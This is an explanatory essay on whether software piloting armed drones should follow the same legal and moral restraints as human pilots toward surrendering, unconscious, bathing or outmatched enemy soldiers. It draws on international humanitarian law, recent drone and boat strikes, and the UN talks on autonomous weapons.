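# Should AI drone pilots follow the same ethics as human pilots on killing defenceless combatants?

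## Who counts as defenceless, and what is an AI drone pilot?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customary rules that govern how wars are fought, generally lets combatants kill enemy combatants, but it forbids attacking those who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. Some fighters have also spared enemies they could legally kill. Russia and Ukraine are now testing armed drones whose software picks the target. Whether that software should follow the same restraints as human pilots, or stricter or looser ones, depends partly on who counts as defenceless and partly on how much of the decision the software takes over.

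Defenceless combatants are enemy fighters who cannot defend themselves at the moment of attack, whether or not the law protects them. Suppose an armed drone is circling above four enemy soldiers, all of them defenceless in this sense. One has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. Another is unconscious from his wounds. A third is bathing in a river, unaware of the drone, with his weapon on the bank. The fourth is holding a rifle and has not surrendered, but he can neither hit the drone nor get away from it.

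IHL protects the man with raised hands and the unconscious man because both are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law, quotes the treaty definition, which covers a fighter who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A fighter who wants to surrender must show it, and dropping his rifle and raising his hands is enough. A wound alone does not protect a fighter, and a badly injured man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. The wounded man in the example is protected because he is unconscious.

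An enemy soldier caught bathing is what philosophers call a naked soldier, a phrase Michael Walzer coined when writing about soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot bathing enemies. The term is metaphorical and also covers a soldier who is asleep or smoking. The philosopher Daniel Restrepo argues that such soldiers should be spared. According to *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, a paper by his critic Zając, Restrepo defines them by two features: they are extremely vulnerable because they wrongly believe themselves safe, and they are doing something of no military value. Both features are necessary, so a sentry who has not noticed the drone does not qualify, because he is on duty even though he is as exposed as the bather.

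The man with the rifle is an outmatched soldier, meaning that he is armed and not surrendering but cannot harm or escape the weapon attacking him. Zając points out that a fighter can be wholly at the mercy of one enemy and still be a mortal threat to somebody else, and this man could still shoot an infantryman or a villager. If he knows about the drone, he may also be able to surrender by dropping the rifle and putting his hands up. The bather has no reason to surrender because he does not know that he is in danger.

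The law ordinarily lets a pilot kill both the naked soldier and the outmatched soldier, though some people contest this. Restrepo holds that the spirit of the law, if not its letter, already protects the naked soldier. It could also be argued that the treaty's protection for people in the enemy's power covers a man whom a drone can kill whenever its operator likes. Most of the moral dispute concerns these two soldiers. Hardly anyone defends shooting a man with his hands up, and the difficulty in his case is mainly recognising that he is surrendering.

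### Law, duty and honour

A pilot who wonders whether he may fire on the bather could be asking about three different things.

He could be asking about legal rules. States make these rules, which apply equally to both sides, and courts can punish people for breaking them. Soldiers also have to be able to follow them in combat, which is one reason to tie protection to things an attacker can observe.

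He could also be asking what he owes the bather. If he has a moral duty to spare the bather, then killing him wrongs the bather himself, even if no court would ever prosecute it. Restrepo believes that killing such a man is wrong in most circumstances. Zając replies that eating, sleeping and washing help keep an army's soldiers fit to fight, that the bather will be a threat again within the hour, and that he therefore has no claim to mercy.

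The pilot may also think that the bather has no right to be spared, yet feel that shooting a man in his bath is beneath him. His concern is then with his own honour, which may draw on either of two traditions. Chivalry is the tradition of honour between opposing fighters, and it includes fair dealing and mercy to the beaten. Sportsmanship is the narrower idea that an opponent should have a fair chance. Zając rejects sportsmanship as a guide to killing. "It may be good sportsmanship, but war is not a sport", he writes, and he argues that a soldier who handicaps a just cause for the sake of fair play has not understood the stakes.

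Law, duty and honour all require a pilot to spare the man with raised hands, so the pilot has no need to tell them apart. They can lead to three different conclusions about the bather, and those differences matter more once software replaces the pilot. If the bather has a moral claim to be spared, he presumably has it whether a person or a program is flying the aircraft, since nothing about him has changed. It is less obvious how an ideal of what sort of person a pilot should be would apply to a program.

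### Who, or what, is flying

A pilot in a cockpit sees the target, decides whether to attack, and can die in the attempt. A remote pilot makes the same decision from a distance, over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) does not count a drone as an autonomous weapon if a human operator still makes all the decisions about targets and force, however much electronics it carries. The soldiers under the drone usually cannot hurt its pilot, but others can, and *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026) reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. The drone may be the only enemy the soldiers below can see. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian who said he saw only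 drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered.

With some drones, a remote pilot chooses the target, such as a man or a truck, and software steers the drone through what Kramer calls the "last mile". If a targeted man raises his hands in the final seconds, after the pilot has handed over control, the attack continues unless someone has built the software to detect the gesture.

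An AI drone pilot is software that flies an armed drone and itself decides whether to attack. Some philosophers object to the word "decides". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) insist that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally or legally relevant sense. Here, "decides" means only that no human chooses whether to attack.

These arrangements have no sharp boundaries between them, so Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They also consider which part of an attack the software performs. Military planners divide an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and a drone may do some of these alone and leave others to people. Lundgren and Wood think software that tracks a target a person has already identified is much less problematic than software that finds a target and passes it to a person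 to track. For the four soldiers, the most important steps are those where a person or the software decides that the man is a target and that the attack should go ahead.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use versions of this definition. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, such a system can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator.

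In 2025, delegates argued over including the word "identify" in the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reproduces an earlier draft that mentioned only selecting and engaging. Each function that a definition requires excludes some weapons, so restoring "identify" raised fears of a narrower scope. The chair restored it in the group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 and added a paragraph to calm those fears, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

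Lundgren and Wood argue, by contrast, that the common definitions are too broad. "Selects and engages targets" fits landmines and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. Read literally, it even fits a human infantryman, so their own definition begins with "machine-based". They argue that the UN wording is also too broad, because a system that attacks only objects can still cause loss of life through falling debris.

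Other writers define autonomy much more narrowly. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could truthfully say that it had no fully autonomous weapons by that definition. Under such definitions, a drone can pick out and kill a person without counting as autonomous.

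The broad definition is the better starting point for the four soldiers, since whether the software can rewrite its own goals makes no difference to the bather. But an AI drone pilot is only one kind of autonomous weapon. Nobody expects a landmine to detect a white flag, but a drone with a camera and a program that can tell objects apart is at least a candidate for the rules that a human pilot follows.

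### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. According to Kramer, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told him that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians.

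The account comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who say that the drone had no antenna for an operator to steer it and that none of the roughly six drones in its group was sending radio signals. They also say that they could read the unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer on board, including code that showed which kinds of object the software was to attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the modules that the reporters photographed, but those came from two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the story by a Russian outlet in exile, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The evidence that Russia is testing drones of this kind is therefore good, but only the Ukrainian side's testimony supports the claim that software alone guided this one.

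Under the UN group's definition, it probably acted autonomously even if people chose the petrol station. In the United Nations transcript of the group's September session, the chair explains that a weapon still meets the definition if humans set a class of targets and the system chooses which objects in that class to attack.

The Zaporizhzhia strike makes it plausible that an army has already taken the human out of the final choice of target, using a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It does not settle anything about defenceless combatants, because the dead were civilians, the software was looking for tanks of gas, and the drone missed. An unconfirmed Ukrainian test of about 2024 would be a closer case. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that drones in that test killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Developers can train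 the sort of software used in Zaporizhzhia on other categories, and Kramer gives "person" as an example. All four soldiers under the drone are persons, so a system that recognised only that category would attack the man with his hands up as readily as the man with the rifle.

### The possible answers

The simplest proposal is that an AI pilot should follow the same rule as a human pilot. It would spare the surrendering soldier and the unconscious one, but could kill the soldier bathing naked and the outmatched soldier. The law binds all human pilots, but some hold themselves to a stricter standard. An AI pilot that followed only the law would kill bathing soldiers whom some human pilots would spare, so "the same rule" could mean either the legal minimum or the conduct of the more merciful pilots.

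A stricter rule might extend protection to the naked soldier, the outmatched soldier or both. It might instead leave the protected groups as they are and require more certainty before the drone fires on someone who could be surrendering. The obvious argument for a stricter rule is that the drone has no life to lose, so it risks less by waiting.

The serious argument for a looser rule concerns how much the drone must notice, not whether it may kill men with their hands up. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law judges each fighter on the information reasonably available to him, so a pilot need not recognise an incapacitated man whom only an infantryman in the same trench could identify. If the same reasoning applied to a drone with a poor camera, an unconscious soldier would still be legally protected but would lose much of that protection in practice, because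 the drone might not be able to tell that he was unconscious. Much also depends on what the drone is compared with. Kramer reports that some experts think armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because a shell cannot detect what it will hit. A drone that recognised half of all surrenders would be better than artillery but far worse than a careful pilot.

The remaining answer is that no machine should have this role. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target human beings, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a ban would rule out an AI drone pilot in all four soldiers' cases. It might not have covered the software in Zaporizhzhia, which was targeting propane tanks, unless that software also counted as unpredictable.

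States have not accepted the ban. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The group starts from a text that is narrower than many delegations wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version covers only IHL, where earlier wording covered all international law, and drops a reference to ethical considerations. Unless it also banned weapons that target people, an instrument based on that text would restate the protection of the surrendering soldier and the unconscious one and leave the other two men as lawful to kill as they are now.

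## Whom does the law forbid a pilot to kill?

The rules protecting surrendering and unconscious soldiers come mainly from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It governs wars between states, and both Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States never ratified it, but the US Department of Defense agrees that an army must accept an enemy's surrender. The ICRC regards the ban on attacking people who are out of the fight as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty and applies in civil wars too.

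Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, bases the ban on killing people who have surrendered on two principles. Military necessity permits force only so far as it serves a legitimate military purpose, and killing someone who has surrendered serves none. Humanity requires respect for the dignity of everyone caught up in a war. Buchan notes that these principles usually conflict, but here both forbid the killing. In the case of the bathing soldier, they do conflict. Killing him removes a soldier who will soon be fighting again, and under the law that outweighs his helplessness.

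### Articles 40 to 42

Article 40 forbids a commander to order that there be no survivors, to threaten the enemy with such an order, or to conduct hostilities on that basis. The rule is much older than the Protocol. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, made it unlawful to refuse quarter, meaning mercy to enemies who surrender.

A commander can break Article 40 before anyone fires a shot. Suppose he sends a drone to attack everyone in a trench, and its software cannot stop for a surrender. He has never ordered that there be no survivors, but he is arguably conducting hostilities on that basis. But an artillery barrage cannot stop for a surrender either, and lawyers do not treat every barrage as a refusal of quarter. The accusation would be much stronger if he knew that men were trying to surrender to his drones and kept sending the drones anyway.

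Article 41 protects the individual fighter. It forbids attacking anyone who is "recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. A pilot breaks the rule if he fires on someone whose raised hands he saw, or would have seen if he had looked properly at his screen, but not if he could not have known that the person was *hors de combat*.

A fighter can gain this protection in three ways, and the first is by being in the enemy's power. The clearest case is a prisoner under guard. Buchan argues, however, that a fighter who has not been seized can also be so completely in his opponent's power that he no longer poses a military threat, and that the opponent then may not attack him. This is the best legal argument for sparing the outmatched soldier, but it depends on his posing no threat to anyone. The man with the rifle cannot hurt the drone, but he can still shoot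 at infantry. Buchan also writes that attackers need not offer even a hopelessly outgunned enemy the chance to surrender.

The other two ways a combatant gains protection are by surrendering and by being incapacitated by wounds or sickness. From above, a man lying still could be dead, unconscious, asleep or hiding. The law protects him if he is unconscious but allows a pilot to kill him if he is asleep or hiding.

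Fighters lose this protection if they try to escape or commit a hostile act. According to Buchan, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says hostile acts include resuming the fight when the chance arises, trying to communicate with one's own side, and destroying equipment.

Article 42 forbids attacking anyone who is parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy must give them an opportunity to surrender before attacking, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. According to Buchan, this is the only case in which IHL requires an attacker to offer that opportunity. Article 42 does not protect paratroopers, since they jump in order to fight.

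Buchan's explanation of this rule, that the jump signals the airman is no longer a threat, seems strained, because leaping from a burning aircraft shows only that a man wants to live. If the wind carries him back to his own lines, he may be flying again within days. He is closer to the bather than to the man with his hands up, because he is harmless only for the moment and has promised nothing. States have therefore been willing to protect such a fighter, at least in a narrow case that an attacker can usually see.

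The shipwrecked are protected too. The Protocol defines them as people, military or civilian, who are in peril at sea or in other waters after a misfortune to their vessel or aircraft, and who refrain from hostile acts. They do not have to wave, raise their hands or offer to surrender. The ICRC's statement of the customary rule protects anyone who is "defenceless" because of unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, but it does not list bathing or facing a better weapon.

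### Can a soldier surrender to an aircraft?

During the Iraq war, the crew of a US Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two insurgents. The men got out, and the crew radioed headquarters that the men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew opened fire and eventually killed them both. The exchange became public in 2010, when WikiLeaks published US military logs. Buchan sides with Adam Roberts, a scholar of the laws of war, who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". Roberts thinks ground troops can surrender to an aircraft but must do so clearly and unequivocally.

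The lawyer may have given this advice because a helicopter crew cannot easily take prisoners. Article 41(3) deals with a similar problem. If unusual conditions of combat prevent an army from evacuating its prisoners, it must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The standard example is a patrol deep in enemy territory that cannot bring its prisoners back and must release them rather than shoot them.

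Article 41(3) applies to people who have already fallen into the enemy's power, and it is debatable whether a man with his hands up beneath a drone has done so. Even if he has not, his surrender protects him from attack. The article is still useful because it means a pilot cannot excuse killing the man by saying the drone has nowhere to put him. Buchan adds that an army must not attack those who surrender but has no duty to detain them. A drone can keep watch until infantry arrive, or it can leave. The law accepts that if the drone leaves, the man may be back in his trench with his rifle the next day.

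Buchan proposes a three-part test of surrender. He wrote it for land warfare, and it works for soldiers on the ground trying to surrender to an aircraft.

To surrender, a fighter must clearly show by a positive act that he no longer intends to take part in hostilities. Most military manuals that discuss surrender accept laying down weapons and raising the hands. The ICRC's commentary adds that a soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms while still carrying a weapon, so a pilot cannot assume that everyone carrying a rifle is still fighting. Retreating does not count as surrender. After US forces attacked retreating Iraqi troops in 1991, the Department of Defense told Congress that a retreating army is still dangerous, and cited US troops in Korea who had turned a retreat into a victory over two Chinese armies in 1950.

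States disagree about whether a white flag signals surrender. Manuals from France, Belgium and Cameroon say it does. The United States regards it only as a request to negotiate, and Canada's manual warns that it does not necessarily mean surrender. Britain's manual defines it as a request to negotiate but accepts that, in practice, individual soldiers and small groups use it to surrender. Buchan concludes that waving a white flag is not a legally recognised way to surrender and that manuals which treat it as one are mistaken, though he urges states to clarify the point. A man waving one at a drone is still very probably trying to surrender, and a pilot who has time should find out whether he is.

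The other side must also be reasonably able, in the circumstances, to notice the offer of surrender. Buchan gives the hard case of the breach of the Iraqi lines in 1991, when US tanks with plough blades filled in trenches and buried soldiers, including some who had tried to surrender. The Department of Defense replied that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes the risk that his enemy will not see his surrender or will be unable to halt the assault. Buchan accepts that an attacker moving fast at night may miss a surrender without breaking the law. But a commander who has his enemy pinned down may have to use equipment at hand, such as night-vision goggles or good binoculars, to check for a surrender before attacking again.

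A drone that circles for ten minutes with a thermal camera resembles the commander with binoculars, and its operator would struggle to argue that he could not have looked. A small attack drone in its final second of flight is more like the tank, at least if nobody could have noticed the surrender earlier or diverted the drone. But an army chooses the drone and its sensors, and the Protocol requires those who plan attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets. So a pilot with a poor camera may have an excuse at the moment of attack, while the officer who chose that drone when a better one was available may not.

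The last part of Buchan's test is unconditional submission, which means that a man who has surrendered must keep obeying his captors' reasonable instructions, such as to stand still or lie down. Buchan reports that a British legal chief gave advice on this for the Falklands war of 1982. If some Argentines surrendered while others kept firing, British troops could stay in cover and tell the surrendering men to come forward, provided this did not put those men in danger of crossfire. Refusing to come forward would cancel the surrender.

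This is the hardest part to apply to an aircraft, because many aircraft have no way of giving instructions, and a man can hardly disobey an order he was never given. If he raises his hands and, after some minutes, starts to walk away, the pilot could call it an attempt to escape. Yet a captor who cannot evacuate prisoners must release them, and a man who has received no instructions might reasonably think the pilot has let him go. Neither Buchan's test nor the Protocol gives the pilot a clear way to tell whether the man is trying to escape or believes he has been released. A loudspeaker would help, as would an agreed route to the drone operator's own lines.

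### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The first strike left two survivors. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) describes what followed, based on accounts from people who had seen the video or knew of the official briefings. The men pulled themselves onto the capsized hull and waved their arms while a US aircraft filmed them. US forces did not attack again for about 45 minutes. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, asked his senior legal adviser whether he could lawfully strike again. He then ordered a second attack, which killed both men, and two more missiles sank the wreck. The administration says the strikes killed eleven people.

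According to a lawmaker who spoke anonymously to Turse, Bradley told Congress that his adviser had judged the second strike lawful. The adviser's account is not public. Officials and their supporters have offered at least three justifications that are hard to reconcile.

One defence is that the men had not surrendered. A US official familiar with Bradley's thinking told Turse that the admiral did not see their waving as a "two-arm surrender". Even if he was right about the gesture, the law protects shipwrecked people whether or not they signal surrender, and a man clinging to an upturned hull may be unable to lift both arms without falling off. The Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual*, which Turse quotes, describes people incapacitated by shipwreck as "in a helpless state" and condemns attacks on them as dishonourable and inhumane.

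CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* (2026) reports that the Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress have also insisted that the survivors may still have been in the fight. This argument is relevant because a hostile act would have cost the men their protection. But a source told CBS News that they were trying to climb back onto the boat when the second strike came. People in the water do that to avoid drowning, and neither that nor waving at an American aircraft is a hostile act.

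The third justification is that the second strike was meant to sink the boat, according to two people cited in Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike*, an Associated Press report. This could matter in principle, because IHL allows an attack on a lawful target to kill protected people incidentally if the harm is not excessive. But the wreck would have had to be a lawful target, and the military gain from sinking it at that moment would have had to justify two deaths. That gain is hard to see, since the hull had been drifting for 45 minutes and nothing in these accounts explains why the survivors could not have been rescued first.

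All of this assumes that IHL applied. Common Dreams' *UN Expert Says Trump 'Murder' Spree at Sea* (2026) reports that Trump notified Congress in October 2025 that the strikes were part of a "non-international armed conflict", meaning a war between a state and an armed group. UN human rights experts Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues reject this in *United States* (2026). They argue that there is no armed conflict because there is no combat between two sides, and that drug trafficking is a matter for law enforcement under human rights law. Police may not kill suspects merely for belonging to a gang. If the experts are right, the first strike was as unlawful as the second.

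The administration's claim to be at war therefore does little to justify killing the two survivors. They were shipwrecked under the law of war, and outside a war they were suspects who posed no immediate threat to anyone. The second strike could be lawful only if the United States was in an armed conflict and either the men were still fighting or the wreck was important enough as a target to justify their deaths.

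The campaign has continued, and CBS News reports that the death toll had reached at least 246 by December 2026. It also reports two lawsuits, both over other strikes. Saul (2026) concludes in *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* that the attacks amount to serial extrajudicial killings and may be crimes against humanity. The military paused the strikes for about two months from late June and revised its guidance on identifying vessels, according to the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* (2026). In November, House Republicans blocked, by 211 votes to 204, articles of impeachment against Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that cited the strikes.

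People made every important decision in this case, with a lawyer available and 45 minutes to think. Anyone who proposes that software should follow "the same rule" as human pilots has to specify which version of the rule they mean. If a developer wrote the "two-arm surrender" test into a program, every drone running that program would treat men like these as targets.

### Must an attacker capture when he can?

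Police normally have to try to arrest a suspect before shooting him. Buchan reports that the UN Human Rights Committee found that Colombia had violated the right to life because its police killed people without warning them or giving them a chance to surrender. Some scholars want the same standard in civil wars wherever a government controls an area well enough to make arrests, though Buchan finds the case law contradictory. In wars between states, practice fairly uniformly follows the more permissive rules of international humanitarian law (IHL). That leaves open whether IHL itself ever requires an attacker to capture an enemy who is not yet *hors de combat*.

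The ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* is mainly about when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. But its ninth section argues that, even against people he may lawfully attack, an attacker may use no more force than is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. On this view, it would be contrary to basic humanity to kill an enemy, or to deny him a chance to surrender, when there is plainly no need for lethal force.

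The ICRC's guidance gives the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force. He is taking part in hostilities, so the other side may attack him. But if that side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra risk, and then they should. The ICRC did not expect soldiers to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy, and it thought the restriction would matter little in large battles.

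This section of the guidance was so controversial that some experts the ICRC consulted asked it to remove their names from the project. The guidance, which the ICRC published as its own view, does not bind states.

The American lawyer Ryan Goodman defended a limited duty of this kind in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He argued that if soldiers can put an enemy out of action by capturing him, they should not injure him, and that if injuring him is enough, they should not kill him. He attached many conditions, including that attackers need not take on more risk. Much of his evidence comes from the drafting of the Protocol and from expert meetings on weapons in the 1970s, where he found broad acceptance that the ban on unnecessary suffering also limits needless killing.

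Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied in the same journal that existing IHL contains no such duty. He argued that Goodman had drawn a rule about when armies may kill from material about which weapons they may use, and that states had not accepted that rule in their practice. An enemy fighter remains a lawful target until he is *hors de combat*, and the rules on that status determine whom an attacker must spare.

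Schmitt has the stronger argument about what states have agreed to. A customary rule needs state practice, and few military manuals tell soldiers to consider capture before they shoot at an enemy who is still in the fight. In the most extreme cases, though, the disagreement may make little difference. If soldiers surround an unarmed enemy who cannot resist or run, Goodman would require them to capture him because killing him is unnecessary. On Buchan's wide reading of Article 41, he is already in their power, so they may not attack him.

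Even if Goodman is right about a duty to capture, it would rarely save the bather from a lone drone. The drone cannot arrest him. It could reveal itself and give him a chance to surrender, with no risk to a crew, but he might run for the trees and return to his unit. If infantry were waiting on the riverbank, capture would be realistic, and the ICRC's argument would then apply to him. The same goes for the man with the rifle, except that trying to capture him would endanger the infantry. Whether machines should show more restraint than the law requires, given that they have no lives to lose, is a separate, moral question.

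### Who breaks the law when software fires?

The law places none of these duties on a drone. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks bind people, and that a weapon cannot take on an obligation. In 2019 the states in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The legal question is therefore whether a commander may send an AI-piloted drone that will kill the bather.

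The commander may still lawfully have the bathing soldier killed. The case of the man with his hands up is harder, because Article 41 protects a person who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, and its drafters assumed that somebody would be there to recognise him. With an AI drone pilot, the commander may be many kilometres away and never see the man.

One answer is to treat the drone like a shell. A gunner who fires at an enemy position breaks no rule if a soldier he cannot see raises his hands while the shell is in the air. Similarly, a commander who launches a drone would be judged by what he knew, or should have known, at launch. The alternative is to treat the drone like a pilot and require whoever deploys it to ensure that it responds to what its sensors detect. Article 57 of the Protocol gives this second approach some support, because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend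 an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. Unlike a shell, a drone might clearly record the raised hands on camera, and an army could hardly defend itself by arguing that it had chosen not to have anyone watch the footage.

States have not settled which answer is correct. The choice matters most for a missed surrender, when a system treats a surrendering person as a lawful target. Killing a person who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, but a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who knew that his drones attacked people with raised hands, and sent them to a place where men were giving up, might well be guilty, but one who relied in good faith on software that failed once probably would not be. His state could still be responsible, since the Protocol makes it answerable for all acts by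 members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it.

Human pilots must also refuse clearly illegal orders, a duty that has no equivalent in software. The Pentagon's manual gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked. If software replaces the pilot, the people who build, approve or launch the drone must refuse instead, and they must do so earlier. States already have to review new weapons for legality before using them, which gives some of those people a formal chance to object.

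### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

The ICRC does not think existing law is enough, and since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. It wants to ban those that target people partly for ethical reasons and partly because it is difficult to protect civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat* from them. A drone that attacks only tanks does not have to recognise a surrendering infantryman, though tank crews can also surrender.

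Under the ICRC's proposal, armies would use the remaining systems only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. They would also limit the duration, area and scale of each system's use, and a human would supervise it and be able to step in or switch it off. The proposal would allow the guns that ships use against incoming missiles, but it would forbid AI drone pilots to hunt soldiers, however well they recognised surrender.

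That last consequence is both the proposal's main weakness and its attraction. Nobody would have to decide how reliably software must recognise raised hands, and a ban on a whole category of targets is easier to understand than an error rate. But the ban would also rule out a system that spared more surrendering men than human pilots do, and armies could still shell the same trench with artillery. The ICRC's argument about protecting people who are *hors de combat* would weaken if the technology became good enough, but its ethical objection would not, because it does not depend on the error rate.

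States considered what to do next at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of that year. Instead, the expert group will spend its two extra years developing an instrument and, Anews reports, recommending its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention.

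Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and urged them to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. That majority could not outvote the others in Geneva, because the convention's members decide by consensus and a single objection can block a mandate. If the group recommends a binding protocol and the members adopt it, the protocol will apply only to the states that choose to join.

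## Do honour and sportsmanship protect more people than the law?

Philosophers took the case of the naked soldier from war memoirs. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collected five accounts by soldiers who had an easy target and did not want to shoot. The poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother in 1917 about a German who ran towards Owen's unit with his head down and his arms stretched out, as if about to dive into the ground. Nobody fired because he looked too funny, and they soon captured him. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wandering about at sunrise, apparently enjoying the warmth, and told a comrade to scare him away.

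Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, had more time to think. During the night, he and a corporal had crept into a position overlooking the Austrian trenches, and in the morning he aimed at a young officer. The Austrian lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He believed in the war and knew it was his duty to fire, but he decided that picking out one unsuspecting man and killing him would be murder. He asked the corporal whether he would shoot, and the corporal refused as well.

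Only the German whom Robert Graves saw through a telescopic sight was actually in a bath. He was about 700 yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who was a better shot. The sergeant killed the German, so Graves's reluctance spared him from firing the shot but did not protect the man.

Walzer thought that in each case some ordinary human act had made the enemy look like a fellow man again, but he did not conclude that shooting him would have been wrong. Soldiers train to fight, carry weapons and must fight when ordered. In Walzer's view, even a conscript has therefore let others make him dangerous, and attacking him at any hour violates none of his rights. Walzer saw the refusals to shoot as acts of kindness, similar to what philosophers call supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. He noted that Orwell wrote only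 that he did not feel like shooting, which is different from believing he should not.

The five memoirs Walzer cites are weak evidence of how soldiers usually behave, because soldiers who shot an enemy while he was bathing had less reason to write about it. Olsthoorn (2022) notes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* that Walzer himself regarded sparing an easy target as the exception.

The law once protected targets of this kind. The Lieber Code forbade Union soldiers to fire on outposts, sentinels and pickets except to drive them in or when ordered to. Walzer explains that such limits tend to collapse because the weaker side always goes back to ambushes and sniping. If soldiers could attack only enemies who were actually fighting, the larger and better-equipped army would win nearly every war.

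### Larry May and the line between combatants and civilians

The permission to kill the bather depends on dividing people into combatants and everybody else. The philosopher Larry May argues in *Killing Naked Soldiers* (2005) that the bather shows how unstable these groups are. The bather belongs to an army, but while he is in the water he is only doing what a civilian might do. May concludes that the traditional principle draws no clear, morally relevant line between the two groups. He still wants such a line, but his would restrict tactics far more than people normally accept.

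May argues in *War Crimes and Just War* (2007) that soldiers must act "with mercy and compassion", even though they are allowed to kill enemy soldiers. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds citizens collectively responsible for the soldiers they send to war. Because war threatens to turn those soldiers into thugs and murderers, he argues, citizens must instil in them an unusually strong sense of honour, and he thinks a readiness to show mercy is essential to it.

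In practice, May asks whether a person can defend himself. The bather cannot, so he is not a combatant while he is undressed and unarmed, and the likelihood that he will soon be one again does not justify shooting him now. In an emergency, May allows a soldier with no time to think to use the cruder test of going by the uniform, but a soldier with time and information should consider how vulnerable the man is. An infantryman who stumbled on the bather could therefore shoot him, while a pilot who had been watching him for ten minutes should not.

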